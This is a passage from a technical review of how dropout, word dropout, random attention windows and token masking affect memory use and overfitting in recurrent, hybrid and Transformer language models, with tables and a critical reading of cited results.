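Weight decay made little difference here but harmed models trained from scratch. On the copying task, small Mamba-2 models trained on sequences of 50 to 100 tokens and tested on sequences of 150 copied 33.1% of sequences perfectly with weight decay, 42.7% without it, 61.5% with dropout and 68.9% with VPAD. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu used weight decay and no dropout in their training runs, which may have made the failures they studied more severe.

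Dropout on the input could help for the same reason as a different starting state. It varies what the model writes to its state and how fast it forgets, so even short sequences produce a wider range of states. Vasylenko and colleagues did not test this explanation. They attribute the benefit to reduced overfitting to the training length, which they also found in Transformers, where there is no recurrent state.

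## Omission that makes a model use its memory: text autoencoders and hybrid attention models

Random omission can also make a model use a memory that it would otherwise neglect. If nearby information is enough for most predictions, the model learns to use that information and its long-term memory stays almost untrained. Hiding the nearby information some of the time makes the memory necessary for more predictions. Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, hid words from a network that reconstructs sentences, and Cabannes, Beck and colleagues (2025), in *Short window attention enables long-term memorization*, randomly shortened an attention window. Both methods increased the use of memory, but hiding words made text prediction worse, while shortening the window did not. Later experiments suggest that some of the neglect in hybrid models disappears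 with longer training.

### A code for the whole sentence

An ordinary recurrent language model has no fixed place to store the topic or style of a sentence, because its state changes with every word. Bowman and colleagues added one by building a variational autoencoder from two LSTMs. The encoder reads a sentence x and outputs a mean and a variance for each entry of a vector z, the latent variable. The program draws z from the normal distribution with those means and variances. The decoder then reproduces the sentence word by word, using z and the preceding words. To write a new sentence, the program draws z from a standard normal distribution, the prior p(z), and runs only the decoder.

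Training minimises

```
L = - E_r[ log p(x | z) ] + KL( r(z | x) || p(z) )
```

where r(z | x) is the encoder's distribution. The objective has the same form as the one behind variational dropout, but the random quantity is now a code for one sentence instead of the network's weights. The first term is the cost of reconstructing the sentence. The second is a charge for the information in z. For one entry with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the charge is

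```
KL = ½ (μ² + σ² - ln σ² - 1)
```

If μ is 0 and σ is 1 for every sentence, the penalty is zero and z carries no information. Setting μ to 1 and σ to 0.5 raises the penalty to 0.82, which lowers the total loss only if z reduces the reconstruction loss by more than that.

In nearly all of Bowman and colleagues' first attempts, the KL term fell to zero and stayed there. This failure is called posterior collapse, and *λ-VAE* (2026) notes that it can be partial or complete. An LSTM that receives all the preceding words is already a good language model, so it can do well without z. Early in training, z is also mostly noise that worsens the LSTM's predictions, so the decoder learns to ignore it. Almost no gradient then reaches the encoder, and z never becomes useful. Earlier image autoencoders avoided the problem because their decoders predicted each pixel independently and needed z to make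 the pixels consistent with one another.

### Hiding words from the decoder

Bowman and colleagues used two remedies together. KL annealing multiplies the KL penalty by a weight that rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the model can at first store information in z without penalty. Word dropout replaces randomly chosen words in the decoder's input with the "unknown" token.

Suppose the decoder has to predict "port" in "the ship left the port". It would normally have received "the ship left the". If word dropout hides "ship" and the second "the", it has received only "the _ left _", and a z that records a nautical topic becomes valuable. The encoder still reads the full sentence, and the decoder still has to predict every word. (Unlike the word-type dropout in variational LSTMs, this method makes a separate draw for each occurrence of a word.)

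Ordinary dropout on the decoder's word vectors did not make the model use z, probably because a word vector with some entries missing still identifies the word.

On the Penn Treebank, the average costs per test sentence, in natural-log units, were as follows:

| Decoder's input | LSTM without z | Autoencoder, total | KL part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preceding words | 100 | 101 | 2 |
| No words at all | 135 | 125 | 15 |

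With the preceding words available, z held enough information to distinguish about seven equally likely kinds of sentence. It lowered the reconstruction loss by only 1 while adding a penalty of 2. The autoencoder's total loss is an upper bound, so its true loss may be slightly lower, but there is no sign that z improved prediction. Without the two remedies, z collapsed and the model performed as well as the plain LSTM.

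With no input words, z was clearly useful. It lowered the reconstruction loss from 135 to 110, a net gain of 10 after the penalty for using z. But the total loss was still 25 higher than an ordinary LSTM's, so z, which encodes the whole sentence, was a poor substitute for the input words.

The autoencoder did better than the plain LSTM at filling in the missing last fifth of a sentence from a novel. An LSTM classifier distinguished the autoencoder's sentences from real ones with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 88.9% for the plain LSTM's. The set-up favoured z because both models wrote from right to left, so the plain LSTM had to propose the last word before it had received any of the others.

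Later researchers have kept word dropout or tried to make it unnecessary. According to *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022), annealing the KL penalty usually fails once the penalty reaches full weight, unless training also uses word dropout or stops early. *Generating Sentences Using a Dynamic Canvas* (2018) trained a different kind of decoder with and without 30% word dropout to show that the decoder did not need it. *Autoregressivity in the Latent Space of a GP-VAE Language Model* (2025) moves the dependence between steps into the latent variables and lets the decoder produce all the words in parallel.

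*MacTok* (2026) hides part of the image from the encoder instead, and the decoder has to reconstruct the whole image. It aims to prevent collapse from a different cause, the combination of strong compression and a heavy KL penalty.

### How a long window weakens long-distance recall

Hybrid language models can fail to use their memory for a similar reason. Like linear attention, full attention uses queries to retrieve values by their keys, but it stores each token's key and value separately, so it can retrieve details exactly. Its storage therefore grows with the text. Sliding-window attention stores only the most recent tokens. A recurrent layer summarizes the whole text in a fixed-size state, but less precisely.

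Cabannes and colleagues alternated sliding-window attention with xLSTM layers, descendants of the LSTM whose memory is a matrix like that of gated linear attention. Suppose the model needs a name that last appeared 500 tokens ago. With a window of 2,048 tokens, attention can copy the name directly, and training strengthens that route. With a window of 128, the name has left the window, so the recurrent layers have to retain it. (Several attention layers could pass it along in stages, but they probably seldom do so over long distances.)

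Most of the information that helps predict the next token is in the previous 2,048 tokens. A model with a long attention window can therefore do well in training without learning to recall anything through its recurrent layers. This weakness appears only on texts much longer than the window.

The main experiments used models with 1.4 billion weights, trained on 150 billion tokens in sequences of 16,000. In the recall tests, from the RULER benchmark, models must find facts hidden in long texts. In the simplest test, models with windows of 128 to 512 tokens found about 30% of the facts in texts of 131,000 tokens, while the model with a 2,048-token window found almost none. Averaged over all tests and lengths, the model with the shortest window scored 16 points higher than the one with the longest. The paper reports this as a relative gain of 88.9%, which implies averages of about 34% and 18%.

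A further comparison supports this explanation. A model with 2,048-token windows and no recurrent layers recalled about as much as the hybrid with the same window size, so the hybrid's recurrent layers seem to have added little. With 128-token windows, the two kinds of model performed differently.

A very short window also lowers scores on short texts, with an average across twelve tasks of 39.81 for a window of 128 and 40.88 for a window of 2,048. Lengthening the window after training does not help, because accuracy collapses when attention covers distances it never handled in training.

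### Drawing the window at random

To get the benefits of both lengths, Cabannes and colleagues randomly chose a window of 128 or 2,048 tokens for each batch, with equal probability. In the last 10% of training they always used 2,048, as in testing. For a model with 7 billion weights, they raised the probability of the short window to 0.75. They describe the method as a form of dropout on attention.

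The table gives average recall on the RULER tests and average scores on the short-text tasks:

| Window in training | Recall, 1.4 billion | Short texts, 1.4 billion | Recall, 7 billion | Short texts, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 128 | about 34 | 39.81 | 34.76 | 48.80 |
| Always 2,048 | about 18 | 40.88 | 29.52 | 49.32 |
| Random throughout | 36.61 | 40.62 | 37.73 | 48.95 |
| Random, then 2,048 | 34.55 | 40.81 | 37.87 | 49.52 |

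Random windows matched or beat the short window on recall and scored close to or above the long window on short text. They also gave the lowest perplexity on code at both sizes.

The larger model's results depend heavily on the probability of using the short window. At 0.5, its recall was 30.78%, barely better than with a fixed long window, and at 0.9 it was 34.55%. Cabannes and colleagues compared these probabilities on the same tests they report, so the advantage of 0.75 may be partly luck. An xLSTM of the same size with no attention also recalled 37.19%, but scored only 48.15 on short texts. So at this size, random windows mainly let the model gain from attention without losing recall.

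Results on more realistic long-text tasks were mixed. With xLSTM layers, random windows did best on LongBench's question-answering and summarisation tasks and on BABILong. When Cabannes and colleagues replaced the xLSTM layers with Gated DeltaNet, another form of linear attention, the fixed long window did better on both benchmarks, scoring 11.42 against 9.94 and 8.95 against 7.21. Random windows still did clearly better on a RULER test, scoring 40.90 against 28.80. The evidence that random windows help is therefore stronger for finding stated facts than for using long documents more generally.

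### Omitting the whole window

A hybrid model can make less use of its linear attention when it is converted from a trained Transformer. Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods*, examined conversions that combine a 64-token window with linear attention in the same layer. A converted Mistral model with 7 billion weights averaged 65.48% on six benchmarks with both parts active and 65.56% with linear attention switched off. With only linear attention it averaged 34.78%, about the same as with no attention at all.

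The training objective seems to be the cause. Linear attention alone scored 35.41% when the two parts had been trained to reproduce the original attention output together, but 47.23% when linear attention had been trained to reproduce it by itself.

Their remedy, Scheduled Sliding-window Dropout, removes the window's entire contribution 90% of the time in the first epoch of fine-tuning, 75% in the second and 50% from then on. After this training, switching off linear attention clearly lowered accuracy. A constant rate of 50% with a narrower window worked about as well for a Llama model and slightly less well for Mistral, so the gradual schedule may not be necessary.

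Random windows can also make one model usable at several settings. Du, Hu and colleagues (*Native Hybrid Attention for Efficient Sequence Modeling*, 2025) trained a 24-layer model this way and then changed its windows without retraining. On a test of extracting facts from documents, it scored 53.68% with full attention in every layer and 44.96% with full attention in one layer out of eight. It scored only 16.71% with no window, so training with random windows did not make the compressed memory an adequate replacement for attention.

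### When the omission stops

Word dropout and random windows both leave the long-term memory itself intact, but they differ in how much of the nearby information they remove:

| | Word dropout | Random windows |
|---|---|---|
| What the program hides | Any of the preceding words | Direct access to tokens beyond the latest 128 |
| What it protects | The code z and the encoder's input | The latest 128 tokens and the recurrent state |
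| Cost | Slightly worse prediction on the Penn Treebank, much worse with every word hidden | Little or none on short texts |

The nearest words are usually the most useful for prediction, which helps explain the difference in how much omission hurts performance. The training objectives also differ. An autoencoder's objective penalizes every bit of information in z, so collapse can be the best solution if z doesn't help enough. A hybrid's objective doesn't penalize use of the recurrent state, so neglecting that state wastes capacity that could improve predictions.

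It is less clear whether Bowman's decoder still uses z when it receives every word. On a collection of 80 million sentences from books, models trained with more word dropout had a higher KL term when tested with every word given to the decoder. But the KL term depends only on the encoder, so it measures how much information z contains, not how much of it the decoder uses.

The generated sentences are better evidence. The decoder always chose the most probable next word and received all its own earlier words, so any variation had to come from z. Without word dropout, the examples were stock phrases such as "thank you," he said. With a keep probability of 0.75 they were more varied, but at 0.5 they became repetitive. Bowman and colleagues gave only a few examples and did not test whether z would collapse again if training continued without word dropout.

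Cabannes and colleagues stopped the omission for the last 15 billion tokens of training, so the long window was always available. Recall fell by 2 points in the smaller model and stayed the same in the larger one. This was a weak test, because their schedule had already lowered the learning rate to about 3% of its peak. Longer training at a higher rate might make the models underuse their memory again.

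### Full attention and the role of recurrent layers

Cabannes and colleagues found that long windows also weaken recall in hybrids that use full attention instead of recurrent layers. In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens by tracking retrieval heads, the parts of attention layers that find distant information. These heads developed more slowly with a 2,048-token window than with shorter ones. The researchers call this large-window laziness.

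The effect on long-text prediction was largest after about 100 training tokens per weight and had shrunk greatly by 1,000. Cabannes and colleagues' smaller model received about 107 tokens per weight, so longer training might have reduced its problem too. Their larger model does not fit this pattern, because it received only about 21 tokens per weight yet showed a smaller gap between windows.

In a hybrid model, full attention can be the easy source of information that leaves another memory unused. Qiao and colleagues found that limiting the recurrent layers of trained hybrids to roughly the last 2,048 tokens hardly changed long-text prediction, while the same limit on full attention made it much worse. They improved recall without using omission, by removing position information from the full-attention layers of a hybrid with 128-token windows. This raised the RULER score of a model with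 0.66 billion weights from 46.13 to 52.88.

The best window also depends on the stage of training. Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, first trained hybrids on sequences of 4,000 tokens, and those with shorter windows performed better on longer texts. When training continued on sequences of 32,000 tokens, lengthening the window helped, and 2,048 tokens worked best. With a 128-token window, this later training had mostly changed the window layers, which could not attend to distant tokens. Cabannes and colleagues also used the long window at the end of training, though they kept the sequence length constant.

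*Sparse Delta Memory* (2026) adopted the short window but not the randomness. It uses a window of 128 tokens to avoid "harmful competition" between short-range and long-range layers, citing Cabannes and colleagues.

A recurrent layer that stores little distant text may still be essential for recall. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave hybrid models from the Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 families a list of eight word pairs and asked for the partner of one word. In a Qwen model with 9 billion weights, they replaced the output of one block of linear-attention layers at the end of the prompt with the output from a prompt that asked about a different word. The model then answered the other question in 97% to 99% of cases.

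The linear-attention layers built the query, and full attention used it to look up the answer. This is consistent with Qiao and colleagues' results, because the question came at the end of the prompt and the recurrent state had to hold it for only a few tokens. Making such a layer store more distant text may therefore not improve the model's recall.

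## Large language models: no dropout on fresh data, token dropout on repeated data

Most large language models are trained without dropout. A model trained on each text only once has little opportunity to overfit, and dropout makes it slightly worse. When text is scarce and has to be repeated many times, regularisers help, including token dropout, which hides some of the input tokens. Strong weight decay also works well on repeated text, and several of the studies that favour dropout or masking probably used weight decay too weak for a fair comparison.

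### Why attention tolerates ordinary dropout

The reason for leaving dropout out is not that it would damage the memory. At every step, attention reads a weighted sum of the values v_i that it has stored for earlier tokens. With dropout on the attention weights, the result at step t is

```
o_t = Σ_i (m_(t,i) / q) a_(t,i) v_i
```

where a_(t,i) is the weight on token i and m_(t,i) is its entry in a fresh mask. A zero hides token i from one reading but leaves v_i in storage, so the next step can still read it. With q = 0.9, a token from 50 steps ago is available to any one reading with probability 0.9, compared with 0.005 for a value in an LSTM cell under fresh masks.

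Transformers can also apply dropout to what each layer adds to its input:

```
h ← h + D(F(h))
```

This applies the idea behind recurrent dropout to layers instead of time steps. As in Zaremba's LSTMs, the number of dropout masks a piece of information passes through depends on the number of layers, not the distance between tokens.

### Pretraining on fresh text

In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) tested whether dropout helps in pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. They trained BERT, which predicts hidden words from the words on both sides, on 10 billion tokens. They also trained two sizes of Pythia, a left-to-right model, with 160 million and 1.4 billion weights, on a large mixed collection called the Pile. The dropout rate was 0 or 0.1 for BERT and 0 or 0.3 for Pythia, with an extra run at 0.15 for the larger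 Pythia. Another variant, early dropout, switched dropout off after the first 35% of training.

The models pretrained without dropout did best on every measure of ability. They had lower loss on held-out text, and Pythia more often assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in BLiMP pairs. After fine-tuning, BERT answered questions about a passage more accurately and was marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Fine-tuning always used dropout because it repeated its data. Early dropout also did worse than none, and a dropout rate of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3.

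Dropout also made facts harder to edit by changing a model's weights. Liu and colleagues changed facts in BERT with two methods and tested whether the changes carried over to other phrasings. MEND, which alters the weights, succeeded more often in models trained without dropout. ReFT, which alters activations, worked equally well with or without dropout. They suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, all of which a weight edit has to change, but they did not look for such copies directly.

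The amount of training is unclear. For Pythia, the paper gives 1.5 million steps in one place and about 220,000 in another, and at the stated batch sizes neither matches its figure of 1.1 billion tokens. The amount matters because models with dropout learned more slowly, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

### Why one pass leaves little to prevent

On a first pass through the training data, every batch is a new sample of text, so the gradient points, on average, in the direction that lowers the loss on unseen text. A chance pattern in one batch affects the weights once, and later batches do not reinforce it. On a second pass, the same chance patterns return, and the model can lower its training loss by memorising them. With fresh data, there is no such memorisation to prevent by adding noise that makes the training text harder to predict.

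Early LSTMs had far more weights relative to their training data than large language models do, and were trained on that data repeatedly. Zaremba's large network had about 70 weights for every word of training text and was trained for 55 epochs. A common rule for large language models is to train on 20 tokens per weight, using each token once.

Researchers now also omit dropout from recurrent models when data are plentiful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) adapted an LSTM recipe from Melis and colleagues, which used variational dropout, by setting the dropout rate to zero for internet-scale text. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) kept a rate of 0.1 in its LSTM but used no dropout in its Transformer, Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet models, all trained on a single pass. Neither paper tested whether its choice of dropout rate affected the results.

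The same reasoning applies to other regularisers. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) found that in single-pass training, stronger weight decay raised the loss at every compute budget.

### Entropy-guided token dropout

According to *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, training on the same text up to four times gives almost the same loss as training on fresh text. But models that have to learn a specialised subject from a small collection are often trained on it many more times than that.

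In *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this case by continuing to train existing models on mathematics. Accuracy rose for about 50 passes and then fell sharply. The loss on easily predicted tokens stayed near zero throughout, while the loss on the hardest quarter fell at first and then rose. They concluded that a regulariser should treat the two kinds of token differently.

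Their method, EntroDrop, uses entropy to measure how uncertain the original model is about each token. If the model gives four candidates probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.17. If all four are equally likely, it is 1.39. The method then works as follows:

1. Before training, the program calculates the entropy of every token in the specialised text, once.
2. It marks the half of the tokens with the lowest entropy as eligible for masking.
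3. At each training step it draws a masking rate between zero and a current maximum, and masks each eligible token with that probability.
4. It replaces the vector of each masked token with the average of all word vectors in the vocabulary. (Using zeros made the gradients explode.)
5. It leaves the general text, which is mixed in to preserve other abilities, unmasked.

The maximum rate at step j follows an S-shaped curve:

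```
maximum rate = 0.1 / (1 + exp(-k (j - j_0)))
```

Here k sets how steep the curve is, and j_0 is roughly the step at which an unregularised model starts to overfit. Masking is therefore negligible while the model is learning useful patterns and increases when memorisation becomes a risk. Even at full strength, it hides only about 2.5% of the specialised text, because the average rate is 0.05 and only half the tokens are eligible.

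Wang and colleagues argue that masking easy tokens reduces redundant training on them. But their formula hides a token only as an input, and the model apparently still has to predict it. A simpler explanation is that the model can guess an easy token from its context, so hiding it varies the repeated text without removing much information. (Bowman's word dropout had the opposite aim.)

### EntroDrop against dropout and weight decay

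The main experiments repeated 20 million tokens of specialised text about 90 times for the smallest model and 30 times for the others. The scores are average percentages on mathematics or programming tests:

| Regulariser | Mathematics, 0.6 billion weights | Mathematics, 1.7 billion | Mathematics, 8 billion | Programming, 0.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.52 | 54.06 | 50.64 | 29.00 |
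| Weight decay | 44.74 | 54.48 | 51.58 | 30.67 |
| Ordinary dropout | 45.00 | 54.06 | 51.40 | 30.67 |
| Token dropout, all tokens eligible | 44.78 | 54.06 | 51.14 | 32.90 |
| EntroDrop | 45.54 | 55.02 | 51.76 | 32.97 |

EntroDrop scored highest in every column, but its lead over the best alternative in mathematics is at most about half a point, and in programming the choice of which tokens to drop made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues selected each method's best checkpoint by its score on these same tests and do not report how much scores vary between runs. Their other tables give 45.32 and 44.94 for what seems to be the same method on the smallest model, a difference as large as its lead.

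The comparison with weight decay is also weak. In its usual form, weight decay shrinks each weight at every step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay strength. With a peak learning rate of 0.00001 and about 1,400 steps, even the strongest setting tested, 0.5, would shrink the weights by less than 1% over the whole run.

EntroDrop's clearest advantage is that it preserves other abilities. After training on programming, ordinary dropout lowered the instruction-following score from 42.4 to 13.5, while EntroDrop raised it to 45.1. This may be due more to leaving the general text unmasked than to which tokens are masked, since masking all kinds of token gave 43.3.

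Stronger masking delayed overfitting but did not always improve performance. Raising the maximum rate from 0.1 to 0.4 lowered the best validation loss from 0.689 to 0.670, but also lowered accuracy from 44.94% to 42.68%. A rise in validation loss can be misleading too. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that many passes over a small set of worked solutions improved reasoning accuracy even though standard measures showed overfitting.

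### What diffusion models gain from masking

Interest in token dropout comes partly from diffusion language models. For each training text, a diffusion model draws a masking rate between 0 and 1 and hides that share of the tokens, so it rarely receives the same input twice. It learns to restore the hidden tokens from the context on both sides. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that such models kept improving on repeated text after left-to-right models had begun to overfit.

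Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, separated the masking from the rest of the method. They trained models with 0.6 billion weights for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. One was a left-to-right model that received masked input, as a diffusion model does, but still predicted the next token. The scores are average accuracies on six tests of language and common sense:

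| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Left-to-right, weight decay 0.1 | 46.83% |
| Left-to-right, masked input | 47.98% |
| Diffusion | 48.08% |
| Left-to-right, weight decay 0.5 | 49.95% |
| Left-to-right, dropout 0.1 in the feedforward layers | 51.30% |

Masked input alone accounted for 1.15 of the 1.25 points that separate the diffusion model from the ordinary one, and the two models with masked input had nearly identical loss curves. This is good evidence that masking explains most of the diffusion model's advantage. But ordinary dropout and stronger weight decay both did better than masking, so diffusion models may have looked good partly because the models they were compared with had too little regularisation.

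The position and strength of the noise also mattered. Hiding 10% of the input tokens did not fully prevent overfitting, while hiding 30% or 50% did. Dropout on the attention weights stopped the validation loss from rising but hardly improved the test scores. In the feedforward layers, which process each token separately, rates of 0.1 and 0.3 worked well and 0.5 was too high. Dropout may work better in the feedforward layers because models seem to store much of their factual knowledge there, so the noise may interfere more with memorisation.

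Gao and colleagues do not state whether these scores come from the end of training or from each model's best point. The ordinary model started getting worse long before the end, so which one they used could change the size of every gain.

### Early stopping and stronger weight decay

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, measured both points. Their method replaces 15% of input tokens with random ones. A model trained this way cannot fully trust its context, so its predictions move towards the average frequencies in the text:

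```
prediction = α × (true probability) + (1 - α) × (average frequency)
```

Here α is the probability that the context is genuine. If α is 0.9 and a token's average frequency is 0.05, a true probability of 0.95 becomes 0.86, and one of 0.20 becomes 0.185. The distortion is largest when the next token is predictable. The distortion is present from the start, but the benefit appears only once the model begins to memorise.

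The experiments fit this account. On artificial sequences with abundant data, token replacement raised the loss by 0.02 to 0.05. On Korean web text read about 22 times, it lowered the final loss by 0.93 but the lowest loss by only 0.06, so early stopping alone would have given most of the benefit. On the artificial sequences, the model trained with replacement reproduced more of its training text word for word, but its predictions on new text suffered less.

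Some of the remaining benefit depends on weak weight decay. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a decay strength of only 0.033. Random replacement lowered their model's best loss from 4.015 to 3.841, and masking to 3.910. But in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues found that the best weight decay on repeated text is about 30 times the standard strength.

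Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, applied this to both kinds of model. With 257 million weights and 100 million tokens of text, the validation losses were:

| Model | Standard weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

Strong weight decay eliminated the diffusion model's lead, although that model's loss of 3.48 is an upper bound and the true value may be lower. Xu and colleagues then added a second prediction loss, calculated on a masked copy of each text. This lowered the loss further at every model size, by 0.006 for the smallest and 0.03 for the largest, and they estimate that the improvement is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text. Masking therefore helps even with strong weight decay, but much less than Chen's results suggest. The largest gain on a practical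 test was from 45% to 55% on yes-or-no questions, but guessing would score 50%.

Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, seem to contradict this, since weight decay made no clear difference in their models and dropout helped greatly. But they tried weight decay strengths only up to 0.4, whereas *Pre-training under infinite compute* reports best values of 1.6 and 3.2 for two model sizes. Their dropout results are more informative because they varied how often the text was repeated while keeping the total amount of training the same. High dropout rates hurt when the model trained on the same text only a few times and helped strongly when it did so dozens of times. No regulariser fully made up for the lack of fresh text.

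*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) varied repeated text by randomly changing how words split into tokens. Stopping this for the last fifth of training helped slightly, but stopping it for the last half made the result clearly worse after 16 passes. This supports EntroDrop's choice to mask most heavily late in training.

### Recurrent models on repeated text

Most recent work on recurrence and repeated text concerns looped Transformers, which reuse the same layers several times for each token. *Loop Before You Leap* (Hotta, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 100 million words, repeated to give a billion words of training. A 12-layer model applied four times scored 5.4 points higher on BLiMP than an ordinary 48-layer model that needs the same computation to run. The deeper model had a lower training loss, which suggests that it overfitted. Looping improved on an ordinary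 12-layer model by only about one point, a difference that could be due to chance, so the looped model's main advantage over the deeper one was having fewer weights. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) supports this interpretation, as it found that the best strength of weight decay rose with the number of layers but hardly changed with the number of loops.

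There is less evidence for models that carry a state through the text. *Sample-Efficient Language Modeling with Linear Attention and Lightweight Enhancements* (2025) trained a Transformer and a relative of the xLSTM for up to ten passes over the same small collections. *What is the Best Sequence Length for BABYLM?* (Salhan, Diehl Martinez and colleagues, 2025) compared Mamba with a Transformer on 100 million words. The first study compared architectures and the second compared sequence lengths, so neither shows whether recurrent models need different regularisers on repeated text.

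Token dropout should at least be safe for a recurrent model's memory, because it masks a token only once, when the model reads it. Vasylenko's experiments with dropout on the inputs to Mamba-2's layers are encouraging, but they tested longer texts, not repeated ones.
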